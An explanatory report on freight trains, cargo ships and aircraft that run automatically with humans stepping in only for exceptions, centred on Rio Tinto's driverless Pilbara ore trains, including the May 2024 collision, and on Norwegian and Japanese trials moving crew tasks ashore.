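# Automated cargo ships, freight trains and cargo aircraft with human intervention only in off-nominal conditions

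## What does it mean for a human to intervene only when conditions are off-nominal?

Companies have built or are building freight trains, cargo ships and cargo aircraft that can make an ordinary trip under machine control, with a person stepping in only when conditions depart from those the designers planned for. One example is the iron-ore railway that the mining company Rio Tinto runs in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. A typical train has three diesel locomotives and 240 wagons, is about 2.5 km long, weighs about 28,000 tonnes and has nobody on board. According to Rio Tinto, a controller in Perth, 1,500 km away, sets the route, and computers then run the train. *Heavy Haul Freight Transportation System*, by Yusuf, MacDonald and colleagues, lists the events that stop the train without any human command: an alarm from trackside equipment such as a hot-bearing detector, a critical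 equipment failure, an obstruction on a level crossing, or a collision. If a detector registers an overheated bearing, the train stops, an alarm reaches Perth, and staff there have to work out what is wrong and whether to send for maintenance.

Until the bearing overheated, conditions were *nominal*, meaning that they were of the kind the automation has the design and the approval to handle alone. All other conditions are *off-nominal*, faults included. Not every one of them needs a person, since a backup sensor may simply take over from a dead one. An *exception* is a departure from nominal conditions for which the design does call on a human, and *supervision by exception* is the arrangement in which the machine runs the trip and a human acts only when an exception comes up. The person who is to respond is the *operator*, on board or elsewhere. (The firm that runs the vehicles is the company.)

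Some off-nominal conditions are ones nobody foresaw, and the system may have neither an automatic response nor an alert for them. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) points out that aircraft occasionally meet conditions outside the limits their designers had in mind, and that the pilot then has to manage with whatever is available.

### Four ways to involve a human

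In the most familiar arrangement, the human drives and automation at most gives advice or a warning. In a second, the machine prepares an action and waits for a human to approve it. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a non-mandatory code from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, applies this arrangement to voyage plans, which the navigation system should not use until the ship's master has approved them. In a third, the machine acts on its own while a human watches continuously and can override it. In the fourth, which is the only one that counts as supervision by exception, the machine acts on its own and the human attends to other things until an alert arrives. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Initial Advanced Air Mobility Operations* (2023) has near-equivalents for the last two, with the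 human "on the loop" when actively monitoring and "over the loop" when monitoring passively until the automation signals a need.

*Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) uses two times to determine whether an operator must keep watch or can wait for an alert. The maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, is the longest an operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time for which the automation can maintain safety by itself. An operator may leave the controls only if $T_{DL} > T_{MR}$. The paper's rough figures for the response time are 20 minutes for a crew that is asleep and one minute for a crew that is awake but busy with another task.

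Supervision by exception also requires a machine that can calculate how long it can hold a safe course and alert the operator early enough. Some automation can hold a safe course for a while but cannot calculate for how long, so the operator has to judge when it is safe to walk away, which amounts to keeping watch. The *takeover* is the whole passage of control from machine to operator, from the alert to the first effective human action. It must be completed within the *time budget*, which is the time between the alert and the last moment at which action can still prevent harm.

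One vehicle can switch between several arrangements in a single trip. Rødseth and colleagues describe a ship whose bridge is empty on a calm night and fully staffed in port.

### Remote, uncrewed and autonomous

Each of these three properties can occur without the other two, though people often use the words as if they came as a set. IMO calls a process autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. That definition doesn't require an empty vehicle. The ship with the empty bridge, for example, has a crew asleep below and needs nobody ashore. Rio Tinto's trains went through a similar stage. They began to drive themselves in early 2017, supervised from Perth and with a person still on board, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World's Largest Robot Hauls Ore Through Western Australia*.

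Remote operation means someone outside the vehicle operates some of its functions. That person may be steering by hand, with no autonomy. Europe's Rail, the EU's rail research body, tested remote driving on a Czech branch line, including over an unprotected level crossing. Operators on shore can also control a ship's engines while its crew navigates. "Uncrewed" means only that nobody is on board, which is also true of a barge under tow.

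A *remote operations centre* (ROC) is a place from which people monitor or control a distant vehicle. *Link loss* is the loss of the data connection between the ROC and the vehicle.

### Where the nominal ends

"Nominal" needs a clear boundary. For a single automated system, that boundary is the *operational design domain* (ODD), the range of external conditions (such as wind speed, wave height and location) and internal conditions (such as the health of the system's own components) in which the system is designed to work. The term comes from the car industry. Rødseth and colleagues objected that the ODD leaves out the division of control between human and machine, on which most autonomous ships will depend, and proposed a wider *operational envelope* (OE) that includes it. *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) had already tied the envelope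 to the requirement that the human gets enough time to understand the situation.

IMO's code now uses both terms, operational envelope (OE) and operational design domain (ODD). The OE describes the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, including the ODDs of its systems. It covers the operating area, weather, connectivity, task allocation and traffic density (for instance, a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles). If a system leaves its ODD but the ship remains within its OE, the ship is in a *degraded state*. If the ship can no longer stay within its OE, it should enter a *fallback state*, a predefined condition such as stopping or holding position. IMO counts a degraded ship as still in normal operation, but in this report any fault is off-nominal.

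These limits also restrict what a company can claim in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. IMO asks that each autonomous system be able to detect whether it is inside its ODD, because the limits are useful only if it can.

### The railway grades and their nearest equivalents

Railways already have a scale that assigns each function of train operation either to staff or to a technical system, running from Grade of Automation 0 (GoA0) to GoA4. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator on unattended passenger trains, reproduces the scale from an international standard for urban transit. The table approximately matches these grades to the four ship categories of Rødseth and colleagues and the four categories that the FAA applies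 to aircraft tasks.

| Grade | Who does what on the train | Nearest ship category | Nearest aircraft category |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Driver runs on sight and keeps speed and distance unaided | Operator exclusive: operator always at the controls | None |
| GoA1 | Driver drives; system secures the route and the gap between trains | Operator exclusive | Assistive: automation helps the pilot do the task |
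| GoA2 | System accelerates and brakes; driver watches the track | Operator assisted: short absences, at the operator's own judgement | Supervised: automation does the task, pilot monitors |
| GoA3 | System also guards against obstacles; attendant on board handles emergencies | Autonomous control: operator away until alerted | Alternative: no monitoring needed, but pilot does the task in some conditions |
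| GoA4 | System runs the train with no staff needed on board; control centre may handle emergencies | Autonomous control from shore, or full autonomy | Alternative, or autonomous: pilot has no means of doing the task |

The comparison fails because the scales measure different things. The railway grades divide functions between staff and system, and the top two differ mainly in whether anyone needs to be on board. The ship categories depend on how long the operator can be away, so a ship with a sleeping crew and an uncrewed ship overseen from a shore centre can fall into the same category. The FAA classifies tasks and avoids the phrase "autonomous aircraft", since one aircraft may have supervised steering and autonomous fuel management. Its "autonomous" category also rules out a human takeover of the task, which is incompatible with supervision by exception. GoA4 doesn't settle the matter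 for trains either, because an unattended train has that grade whether controllers watch it continuously or wait for an alarm.

### What happens in an exception

Every exception follows the same sequence, and each step can fail in its own way.

1. The departure begins. A bearing heats up, fog thickens or a sensor drifts out of calibration, sometimes so gradually that no single moment marks the start.
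2. The machine detects it, if it has a sensor for the condition and a sensible threshold. Otherwise the trip goes on looking normal to everyone in the control room.
3. The machine sends an alert. Link loss can block it, and the fault that caused the exception may have knocked out the transmitter as well.
4. The operator notices. The alert may be one of thirty on the screen, or the operator may be busy with another vehicle. IMO recommends no more than one alert per situation where that is practicable.
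5. The operator understands what is happening. This means building up a picture of a vehicle that the operator was not watching, from whatever the sensors supply, and a wrong first guess can persist.
6. The operator decides what to do. Information may be missing, or it may be unclear who has the authority.
7. The operator acts. The right control may not exist at a distance, or the operator may be out of practice with it. Two control stations may also send conflicting commands, which is why IMO wants control exercised from one location at a time.
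8. The vehicle responds. Commands can arrive late, brakes or rudders can fail, and a 28,000-tonne train needs a long way to stop even when everything works.

Harm starts to approach at the first step, but the operator can respond only after the alert, so slow detection leaves less time to act. For the same reason, designers seldom let the vehicle carry on unchanged until someone responds. The ore train with the hot bearing is already braking when the alarm appears in Perth, and the operator has to diagnose the fault and decide whether the train can move again. The Office of Rail and Road has a strict version of this for unattended passenger trains. After obstacle detection has stopped a train, an authorised person must record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue before the train may restart.

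### Trains, ships and aircraft compared

The human's speed of response matters much more for some of these vehicles than for others, mainly because they differ in whether they can stop safely. A freight train on open track usually can, because it stays where it is and signalling can keep other trains away. A train on fire in a tunnel is an exception. A ship can stop its engines, but wind and current keep moving it, and an anchor is no use in deep water. IMO asks for anchoring gear that works autonomously or by remote command during a fallback. An aeroplane cannot stop until it has landed, so any fallback must involve more flying, on a limited supply of fuel.

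Whether a human can intervene in time also depends on how fast danger develops. Rødseth and colleagues think human backup suits merchant ships better than cars because most ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to catch up. That seems right for the open sea but much less so for a harbour approach. A train may have only seconds before it reaches a truck on a crossing, too little time for anyone in Perth to help, so the protection has to be automatic. In an aircraft, the time available depends on height, so the same fault may leave minutes in cruise but almost none just before touchdown.

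A railway also has the most controlled route. The train cannot steer, and the points where others cross the track are known in advance. Yusuf and colleagues count 42 active level crossings on Rio Tinto's network, each with laser obstacle detection, cameras and lighting. Ships share the water with vessels under human command. Rødseth and colleagues regard this as a basic limit on automatic navigation, because software can model weather and coastlines but cannot reliably predict what the person steering another ship will do. Air traffic control manages traffic in much of the sky, but seeing and avoiding other aircraft has traditionally been the pilot's job, and the FAA lists defining the requirements for automating it among its open challenges.

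The data link depends partly on the route. Railway operators can put radio masts along a fixed line. A ship passes from good coastal coverage to satellite links offshore, and IMO wants connectivity requirements set separately for each phase of the voyage. Aircraft also rely on radio and satellite, but they cannot stop and wait for a lost signal to return. Overall, a mine railway is about the easiest case and a cargo aircraft the hardest. A ship falls somewhere between them, depending on where it is sailing.

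### Why companies want it, and what they give up

Cutting crew costs may not have been Rio Tinto's main reason for automating its trains. An engineer on the project told Business News, an Australian outlet, that the business case rested on safety and on avoiding train stops, though outsiders assumed the company wanted to save on labour. Its drivers had been covering 1.5 million km a year by light vehicle, which the company considered one of the most dangerous parts of its operations. Trains that don't have to change drivers in the desert can also run for more of the day, and Yusuf and colleagues name capacity and shorter journey times as the aims. Recruitment was another factor. Rio Tinto had relied on some drivers from the other side of the country, and automation turned out to protect it when the pandemic closed state borders.

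In 2018, IEEE Spectrum doubted that automating trains would save much on staff. One or two people cost so little compared with the cargo on a train that the savings looked negligible against the $940 million Rio Tinto had spent, and the magazine thought the same of cargo ships. The objection is strong if one person ashore replaces one person on board, because the company still pays a salary and must also pay for a control centre. It is weaker if one person can look after several vehicles, which the FAA calls "one pilot to many". Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects this on long ocean crossings. An operator who has to watch each vehicle continuously cannot look after many, so for companies that automate to save on staff, much of the saving depends on operators not having to watch all the time.

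Without a crew on board, nobody is on the spot when something goes wrong. The Office of Rail and Road observes that train drivers do useful things outside their formal task, such as noting track defects, damaged infrastructure or severe weather, and asks companies to consider how else to get them done. A person on board can also improvise, which is hard to replace with sensors because nobody knows beforehand what problems will require it. People who intervene only occasionally also get less practice. The FAA warns that pilots who routinely use automation may not fly by hand enough to keep the skill, and that automation that reduces workload in normal operation can increase it during a failure.

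## What have driverless freight trains shown?

Rio Tinto's ore trains are the best evidence so far of how freight runs without a crew, because the company has operated them at full production scale with nobody on board since July 2018, using a system it calls AutoHaul. Much of the public detail about the design comes from Jackson's 2019 interview with Shaun Robertson, the company's principal adviser on port and rail infrastructure, for *Railway Gazette International*. Nearly every performance figure also comes from the company. Several parties have given conflicting accounts of the worst accident.

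### How AutoHaul works

AutoHaul separates driving the train from keeping it safe. The safety side depends on the *movement authority*, which permits a train to run only as far as a stated point. The Vital Safety Server, a computer in the Perth operations centre, manages movements together with the equipment that radios authorities to the trains. Rio Tinto's supplier based this system on Level 2 of the European Train Control System, a signalling standard that works without lineside signals. On the locomotive, automatic train protection keeps the train within its speed limits and stops it before the end of its authority.

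Separate computers drive the train. Automatic train operation controls the throttle and brakes, following a plan from a program called the Driving Strategy Engine. New York Air Brake developed that program from an earlier product that advised human drivers. Robertson told Jackson that the program can learn good practice from different drivers and apply the best handling to each stretch of line. A mistake in the driving software may waste fuel or even damage the train, but because the protection system is separate, it should still prevent the train from speeding or running past its authority.

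Both sides share a data radio network, whose base stations are linked by optical fibre. The trains also needed better brakes. With conventional air brakes, the wagons at the back respond late because a change of pressure has to travel the length of the train. Electronically controlled brakes act on all the wagons almost simultaneously, which makes a train more than two kilometres long much easier to handle. Rio Tinto fitted these brakes to 224 locomotives and 13,000 wagons in 2013 and 2014, while the railway was running at full capacity.

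The designers then had to replace the driver's sight and hearing, and they did this more thoroughly at level crossings than elsewhere. If a detector finds an obstruction on a crossing, the system shortens the approaching train's movement authority so that the train stops before reaching it. Cameras at the crossing switch on automatically as a train approaches, so that controllers in Perth can check it. Besides the 42 public crossings, the network has 61 that are closed to the public and give access to farms and utilities, according to the National Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. New procedures replaced the gates at these 61 crossings.

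Between crossings, the train has much less information about what is on the track ahead. Each locomotive has an impact detector and a video recorder, which register a collision after it has happened. A page from Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) describes a Rio Tinto feasibility study of forward-looking cameras, with infrared for night use, and software that could recognise people and other obstructions on the track. The trains presumably had no such system when the study began. The page also describes transponders that Rio Tinto was developing for track worksites that rely on a human lookout. A passing train would read the transponder, sound its horn and flash its lights, as a driver would have done on seeing the workers.

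### A normal trip, and a stop

A driver sets up every driverless trip. Once the train is ready, the driver calls the control centre, sets up the data connection and switches the locomotive to automatic, then climbs down and enables automatic driving with a switch on the outside. Blue lights on the roof show that the train is under automatic control, and small red and green lights by the cab steps show ground staff whether it is safe to board.

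On a normal trip, the controller only has to set the route, and the control system dispatches the train at the right time. Rio Tinto says on-board cameras allow constant monitoring from Perth. However, the automatic responses described below work even when no controller is watching, which makes supervision by exception possible here.

| Event | Automatic response | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Obstruction on a level crossing | Movement authority shortened; train stops before the crossing | Controllers check by camera; the train gets a new authority once the crossing is clear |
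| Locomotive hits something | Train stops; recorder keeps the images | Controller reviews the images and decides whether the train may go on |
| Equipment dragging under a wagon | Train stops | Response team inspects the train |
| Overheated axle bearing | Train slows to 40 km/h until the next defined stopping point | Staff assess the fault and arrange maintenance |

The last row qualifies the earlier example of the hot bearing, since in Jackson's account the train first crawls to a convenient stopping place. This helps because a train stopped mid-section blocks the line and may be hard for a repair crew to reach.

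For many faults, a controller in Perth can do little more than diagnose the problem. Rio Tinto therefore redeployed some of its drivers to rapid-response teams stationed around the network. A team checks the stopped train, makes minor repairs and works with the control centre to reset the automatic driving. If that fails, a team member drives the train back manually. Human intervention therefore involves both remote and on-site work, and includes the time the team takes to drive to the train.

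Carmela Mucciolo, who supervised testing and deployment for AutoHaul, said in a webinar reported by Sneider (2023) that drivers have become technicians who can get a failed system working again, but must also stay able to drive. She described keeping up their driving skills as a challenge. This is difficult because they now drive mostly when something has gone wrong. The company gives them regular training in both driving and technical work.

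Drivers also remain wherever the work is irregular. The company decided at the start to automate only the main line and the mine areas, so a driver is in charge of every train in the ports and coastal yards. When Jackson wrote, drivers also took trains through the loading station at two mines and ran locomotives that helped push trains up steep grades from three others.

### The operating record

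Rio Tinto tested automation on one of its lines after studies in 2006 and 2007, shelved the project during the global recession and finished a full feasibility study in 2011. The trains ran automatically with drivers on board during 2017. Mining Technology reports that company teams and representatives of the regulator watched a pilot run between Wombat Junction and Paraburdoo. Rio Tinto received regulatory approval in May 2018, according to Engineering News' *Rio Tinto autonomous train makes first delivery 280 km away*. On 10 July the first train with nobody on board carried ore from the Tom Price mine to the port of Cape Lambert.

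Driverless operation then expanded quickly. By February 2019, 51 of the 57 trainsets were running unattended. The company did not convert the other six because their rolling stock was near the end of its life. Driverless trains had covered 4.5 million km by June 2019 and more than 33 million km by Mucciolo's 2023 webinar. She said that the fleet had 57 trains, 221 locomotives and 13,000 wagons, and that the railway carried more than 320 million tonnes of ore in 2022. The network has also grown. It had 1,700 km of track in 2019, and a Rio Tinto director puts it at 2,000 km in Monash University's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research*.

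The clearest gain is more consistent journey times. Robertson said that on one section that takes about 25 minutes, human drivers typically varied by five minutes either way, while automatic driving varied by 30 seconds. This matters a lot on single track, because trains in opposite directions have to meet at passing loops and an early or late one holds up the other.

Mucciolo also said that over 98% of missions reached their destination. This is a poor measure of how seldom people have to step in, because it includes trains that were stopped by an incident on the way and later got going again. If a mission is a one-way trip of about 400 km, half the average return distance that Rio Tinto gives, then 33 million km is about 82,000 missions. Just under 2% of those is as many as 1,600 trains that did not arrive as planned, or up to one a day over nearly five years.

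A better measure would be the number of unplanned stops per thousand kilometres. After nearly every such stop, a controller has to find out why the train halted, a team may have to drive to it, and the trains behind may have to wait. Multiplying the rate by the average time needed to clear a stop gives the hours of human work involved, and so how many controllers and response teams the company needs. The rate has to be read alongside the accident record, because a company can lower it by fixing bearings or by making its detectors less sensitive, and only fixing bearings makes the railway safer. The rate also leaves out exceptions the system failed to detect.

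### Derailments

Press reports describe three derailments of AutoHaul trains before the collision of May 2024. Mining Monthly, an Australian trade publication, reported that 20 wagons at the rear of a train derailed on 3 September 2022. *Rio Tinto autonomous iron ore train derailed*, published on the website Mining.com, reports that about 30 wagons derailed some 20 km from the port of Dampier in June 2023. In February 2024, 38 wagons derailed 120 km from Dampier. Nobody was hurt in the last two derailments, and Shaw (2024), in *Rio Tinto's autonomous train derails in Western Australia*, notes that traffic continued on the second track, with returning trains waiting for loaded ones to pass.

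None of these reports gives a cause, so they don't show whether the automation contributed. A broken rail or failed wheel can derail a train whether a person or software is driving. Poor use of the throttle and brakes can also derail a train by letting the wagons bunch up or pull apart too hard, and on these trains that would be a fault in the driving software. The headlines call each one an autonomous train, which suggests that the automation was to blame, but the evidence doesn't support that conclusion.

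The frequency of accidents is not very informative either. Including the collision, there were four in about twenty months. The network's trains cover more than eight million km a year, so that is roughly one accident for every three million km. This overstates the rate, because the period begins and ends with an accident, and it means little without the same figure for the years when drivers were on board.

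### The collision of 13 May 2024

Shortly after midnight on 13 May 2024, a train ran into stationary wagons about 80 km from Karratha. The Mining and Energy Union's *A catastrophic failure of safety systems* (2024) gives the most detailed account, drawing on the accounts of workers who were there. The union represents rail workers in the Pilbara and has an interest in the outcome.

By its account, a loaded driverless train applied too much power over a summit at 8:05 the previous evening and broke in two between the 18th and 19th wagons. A crew took the front part away, leaving 222 loaded wagons on the line. Six workers were at the northern end, preparing to couple the wagons to relief locomotives, when a mayday call at about 12:10 a.m. warned of a possible collision. Two of the six were on board the disabled train and got off. At about 12:23 a.m., a second loaded driverless train hit the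 southern end of the wagons, and three locomotives and some wagons derailed.

The union blames a command called the on-site override, which allows a recovery locomotive to approach a disabled train. The procedure relies on a driver on board to talk to the person in charge of coupling and to stop short. The union believes that controllers in Perth sent the override to the loaded driverless train by mistake, although a supervisor has to check and approve the command. It says Rio Tinto had only recently introduced the override, in response to an earlier collision at Marandoo.

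Rio Tinto and the regulator described the event differently. In a statement quoted in MacNamara's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024), the company agreed that an autonomous train had hit stationary wagons but said no people had been in the vicinity. ONRSR first said that the *recovery* train had reportedly collided with the train it was sent to fetch, which a mechanical failure had disabled. Mining Monthly reported that Rio Tinto rejected the union's claims. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reported a company spokesman as saying that reviews since the collision had left Rio Tinto confident in its signalling, AutoHaul and its operating procedures. Trains also relayed a newspaper report that the company had suspended the override during the investigation. The union took this as a tacit admission, but suspending a suspect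 procedure is a sensible precaution whether or not it caused the collision.

What the accident shows about driverless trains depends on which train struck the wagons. If it was a recovery train with a driver on board, the accident is mainly about how people carry out recoveries, which is also a problem on crewed railways. If it was a driverless ore train, a command designed for a train with a driver reached a train without one, and nothing in the system rejected it. The company's own description fits the second version better. Automatic train protection would not necessarily have helped, because it enforces the authority a train has been given even if a human issued it by mistake.

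The union also does not explain why the brakes failed to come on in a locomotive with nobody aboard, even though it says they come on if a driver does not respond to the override within 30 seconds. Nor does it explain why nobody in Perth stopped the second train. If the union's times are right, someone knew of the danger about thirteen minutes before the impact, which seems long enough to have stopped it.

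The official investigations have not publicly resolved this. By July 2024 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which investigates accidents to find their causes, had decided not to pursue the case, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. The headline is misleading, because a decision not to investigate does not clear Rio Tinto of fault. ONRSR's annual report for 2024–25 lists three investigations that led to charges, all over other accidents, and 33 that were still open at the end of June 2025. The regulator does not appear to have published a finding on this accident.

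Any conclusion about the causes is therefore conditional. The coupling may have broken because of automatic driving, if the union is right about the throttle, or because of a wagon maintenance problem, if a worn part gave way. ONRSR's phrase "mechanical failure" would also cover a worn part. The misdirected override, if there was one, was a failure of both procedure and control system design, because the system let a controller send the command to a train that could not carry it out safely. Nobody has alleged that the track was at fault. In the union's version, both trains were running automatically, but the critical step came during the recovery, when people had begun to intervene and some of the assumptions behind normal running no longer held.

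Crewed trains collide too. Ten weeks earlier, an ore train belonging to BHP, another mining company, had run into the back of a stationary train at Port Hedland. ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024) found that the driver had been under stress and waking often during rest periods. Automation removes the risk of a tired driver, but AutoHaul as built would not have prevented this collision, because it happened in a yard, where Rio Tinto also keeps drivers in charge.

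### What a closed railway makes easier

Rio Tinto owns the track, the trains, the mines and the ports, so when it decided that every wagon needed new brakes, it could order the work and do it in its own workshops. On a public network, the wagons belong to many companies and move between trains, so one owner who declines to pay for new brakes can spoil the benefit for the rest. The Pilbara trains also carry the same load over the same few routes, which gives the driving software a narrow task and many repetitions to learn from.

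A halted ore train mostly delays Rio Tinto's other ore trains, so the company can decide for itself how readily its trains should stop. On a shared line, the same caution would hold up passengers and competitors, who would press for fewer stops. The surroundings are also unusually empty, with one public crossing for about every 40 km of track in 2019. A railway can manage without forward obstacle detection in such a desert, but that would be hard to justify beside a suburban station platform.

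The company still faced some real difficulties. It installed the new signalling on a working railway, as an overlay on the old equipment, with a switch in the cab that let drivers use either. Approval took years of work with the regulator and needed independent safety assessors in France, Italy, England and Australia. Since 2018, crewed and uncrewed trains have shared the network with track workers, and the company built electronic protection for those workers into AutoHaul. Mixed operation is therefore possible, at least where one company controls all the traffic.

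When Sneider wrote in 2023, US railways and unions were still arguing over whether driverless freight trains could operate safely. The railways can cite the 33 million km covered in the Pilbara, but the unions can reply that this was on a private line in a desert. Mucciolo acknowledged that not every railway could afford full automation and recommended adopting parts of it. Train protection, crossing detectors and electronically controlled brakes would all be useful on a train that still has a driver.

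Europe's Rail tried remote driving on the Czech branch line. Driving every trip remotely would save little labour, but the same equipment could let someone in a control centre move a stopped train at low speed while the nearest response team is still travelling to it, provided that cameras on the train show enough of the track ahead.

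## How far have cargo ships moved from crews on board to supervision from shore?

No cargo ship appears to be in regular commercial service without a crew. Shipping companies are moving away from onboard crews one job at a time, more slowly than Rio Tinto, which took the drivers off most of its trains within eight months in 2018 and 2019. A ship's crew does several jobs that can move ashore separately. Engineers monitor the machinery, officers look out for other vessels and steer clear of them, someone moors the ship, and everyone on board fights fires. By mid-2026, three Norwegian cargo ships were sailing without a chief engineer on board, because the engineer worked from an office on land. Four Japanese ships had software that could plan a course around other traffic, but all seven ships still had people on board.

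### Norway: the chief engineer goes first

The Norwegian ships run on batteries and sail short, fixed routes. According to Kongsberg, Yara Birkeland carries containers between the fertiliser company Yara's factory at Herøya and the port of Brevik, while Marit and Therese shuttle across the Oslofjord between Moss and Horten for the grocery wholesaler ASKO. Massterly, a joint venture of the shipping group Wilhelmsen and the equipment maker Kongsberg Maritime, oversees all three from an ROC in Horten.

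Yara Birkeland started with a crew of five. Kongsberg later said the crew was three and expected it to fall to two once the technician moved ashore. It also said the law still required people on the bridge at all times. Robot arms moored the ship.

In slides about its plans, Massterly assigned the lookout's and helmsman's jobs to software. An operator in the ROC would be the officer of the watch, a supervisor there would be the master, and one of the ROC's tasks would be "exception handling". The company expected to transfer its masters, navigators and engineers to the ROC once the ships were fully autonomous, but it moved the chief engineer there before then.

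The chief engineer's job was a sensible one to move ashore first, because much of it is reading instruments, which can be done just as well from a desk in Horten. Keeping watch through the bridge window is much harder to reproduce on shore. In June 2024, DNV, a private classification society that sets technical standards for ships and checks that ships meet them, gave Kongsberg Maritime approval in principle for having the chief engineer work from shore. Kongsberg said the engineer would monitor and control systems including power management, ballast water and deck machinery.

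Massterly's Chief-to-Shore project, which began in November 2024, then put this into practice. According to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*, the project received approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator in October 2025. A trial with three vessels followed in February 2026, after internal testing.

Less work moved ashore than the term "shore-based operation" suggests. On the first three-vessel shift, Kenneth Vestly, a technician in the ROC, worked with bridge teams aboard all three ships. Each ship had one fewer person on board, and those who remained did the navigating. Vestly told Workboat365 that the tools helped but that dialogue with the crew made the arrangement work. If each ship used to carry its own engineer, one person ashore now replaces three at sea, but nothing published from the trial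 shows whether that person could handle faults on two ships at once.

The most recent account found is *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF published after IMO adopted its code for autonomous ships in May 2026. By then, one chief engineer ashore was overseeing all three ships. Marit, built to cross the fjord without a crew, still had two people on board while awaiting final approval. The partners want to move the navigator ashore next, then the captain.

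They also demonstrated in the Oslofjord in late May that one shore crew could manage several vessels as a fleet. In the system they are developing, the crew normally sees only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to give a full picture of that ship. The crew would then supervise navigation by exception, as well as the engines. SINTEF concluded that the demonstration proved the idea feasible, but it coordinated the technical work, so its conclusion is not independent. A demonstration lasting days also falls far short of approval to leave the bridge empty.

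### Empty ships that carry no cargo

Norwegian companies run vessels with nobody on board, but these survey the seabed. Fenstad (2026) reported in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that Reach Subsea's first two uncrewed vessels were working in the North Sea and in Australian waters by May 2026. A vice-president at the company said it had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

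Reach Remote 1 is 24 metres long and replaces a much larger offshore ship. SINTEF puts the savings at 90% of the emissions and 75% of the crew. Much of that comes from the smaller hull, which cargo companies can't copy because their ships still have to carry the cargo. Their savings have to come mainly from having one team ashore look after several ships.

### Japan: what "Level 4" leaves to the crew

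Japan has put more effort into navigation. The Nippon Foundation, a private grant-maker, launched the MEGURI2040 programme in February 2020 because coastal shipping is running short of seafarers. Six ships made demonstration voyages in early 2022. For the second stage, 53 companies formed a single consortium and equipped four ships. Three were existing vessels, and the fourth, Genbu, was designed for automation from the start. Weathernews' *MEGURI2040 Second Stage Results Announced* (2026) lists the dates when the four ships passed the government's inspection.

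| Ship | Type | Route | Passed inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Passenger and car ferry | Shin-Okayama to Tonosho, across the Seto Inland Sea | 5 December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, about 134 m long | Kobe to Tokyo, calling at four ports | 28 January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Carrier for trucks and trailers, about 173 m long | Kushiro to Hitachi, about 1,600 km there and back | 9 February 2026 |
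| Mikage | Container ship, 749 gross tons | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 |

All four are now in commercial service. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) describes them as operating at Level 4, meaning they navigate without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The foundation borrowed the term from the car industry because the IMO was still discussing definitions for ships.

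The ships don't yet navigate with people stepping in only in exceptional cases, because an officer has to keep watch while the software steers around traffic. When the ferry passed inspection, Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism stated in *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025) that for the time being seafarers would always be on board to handle the radio and watch for other ships' lights and shapes. The classification society ClassNK used the notation AUTO-Nav2 in the programme. According to 山田 (Yamada), in *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*, the 2 stands for conditional autonomy, used under human supervision. Only level 3 on that scale would in principle need no intervention.

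MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison of four ships drawn up before Genbu was finished, shows what their systems could not do. All four ships were to have radar, a receiver for the identity and position signals that other ships broadcast, and a planner, software that works out a route clear of collisions and shoals. The ferry's system had no cameras, so her crew had to keep the visual lookout. None of the four systems could understand sound signals or radio calls, including distress calls, and people also had to identify the lights and shapes.

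Those lights and shapes show other ships what a vessel is doing and help determine who has to give way. A fishing boat with her nets out or a ship that can't manoeuvre shows particular lights by night and hoists particular shapes by day. A planner may have a vessel's radar echo and speed but no information that the vessel is towing a net. This is an everyday problem for Hokuren Maru No. 2, because her route is full of fishing boats and often in thick fog.

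The ferry has berthed and left automatically at Tonosho, a narrow port that is very hard to manoeuvre in, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *自動運航船技術を活用した内航海運の課題解決* (2026).

### How much of a voyage runs automatically?

The one published figure comes from early trials of Hokuren Maru No. 2. The Maritime Executive's *K Line Car Carrier Completes Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Voyages* reports that the ship made three three-day voyages in October 2023 and that its autonomous navigation system ran for about 96% of the time on average. The shipping company K Line supplied the figure, which covers only the sea area inside the system's operational design domain (ODD). In a statement reproduced by the Nippon Foundation, K Line said that the crew kept up their normal navigation duties throughout.

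If the ODD covered nearly all of a three-day voyage, the missing 4% comes to almost three hours. That matters little with an officer on the bridge, but on an empty bridge each interruption would be an exception, and it would matter a great deal whether there was one long interruption or fifty short ones. The figure also appears to measure how long the system was running, not how often an officer corrected it during that time. None of the participants seems to have published a comparable figure for the commercial voyages of 2026, or a count of human interventions with their causes.

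Satoru Kuwahara, director of the MEGURI2040 programme, envisions ships that still carry a crew but have no one on the bridge. In *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), published by NYK, one of the shipping companies involved, he says that the system can sail a ship without people on board when conditions permit, but that the consortium did not design it to run hands-off around the clock all year. People are to step in when traffic is dense or the system becomes unstable.

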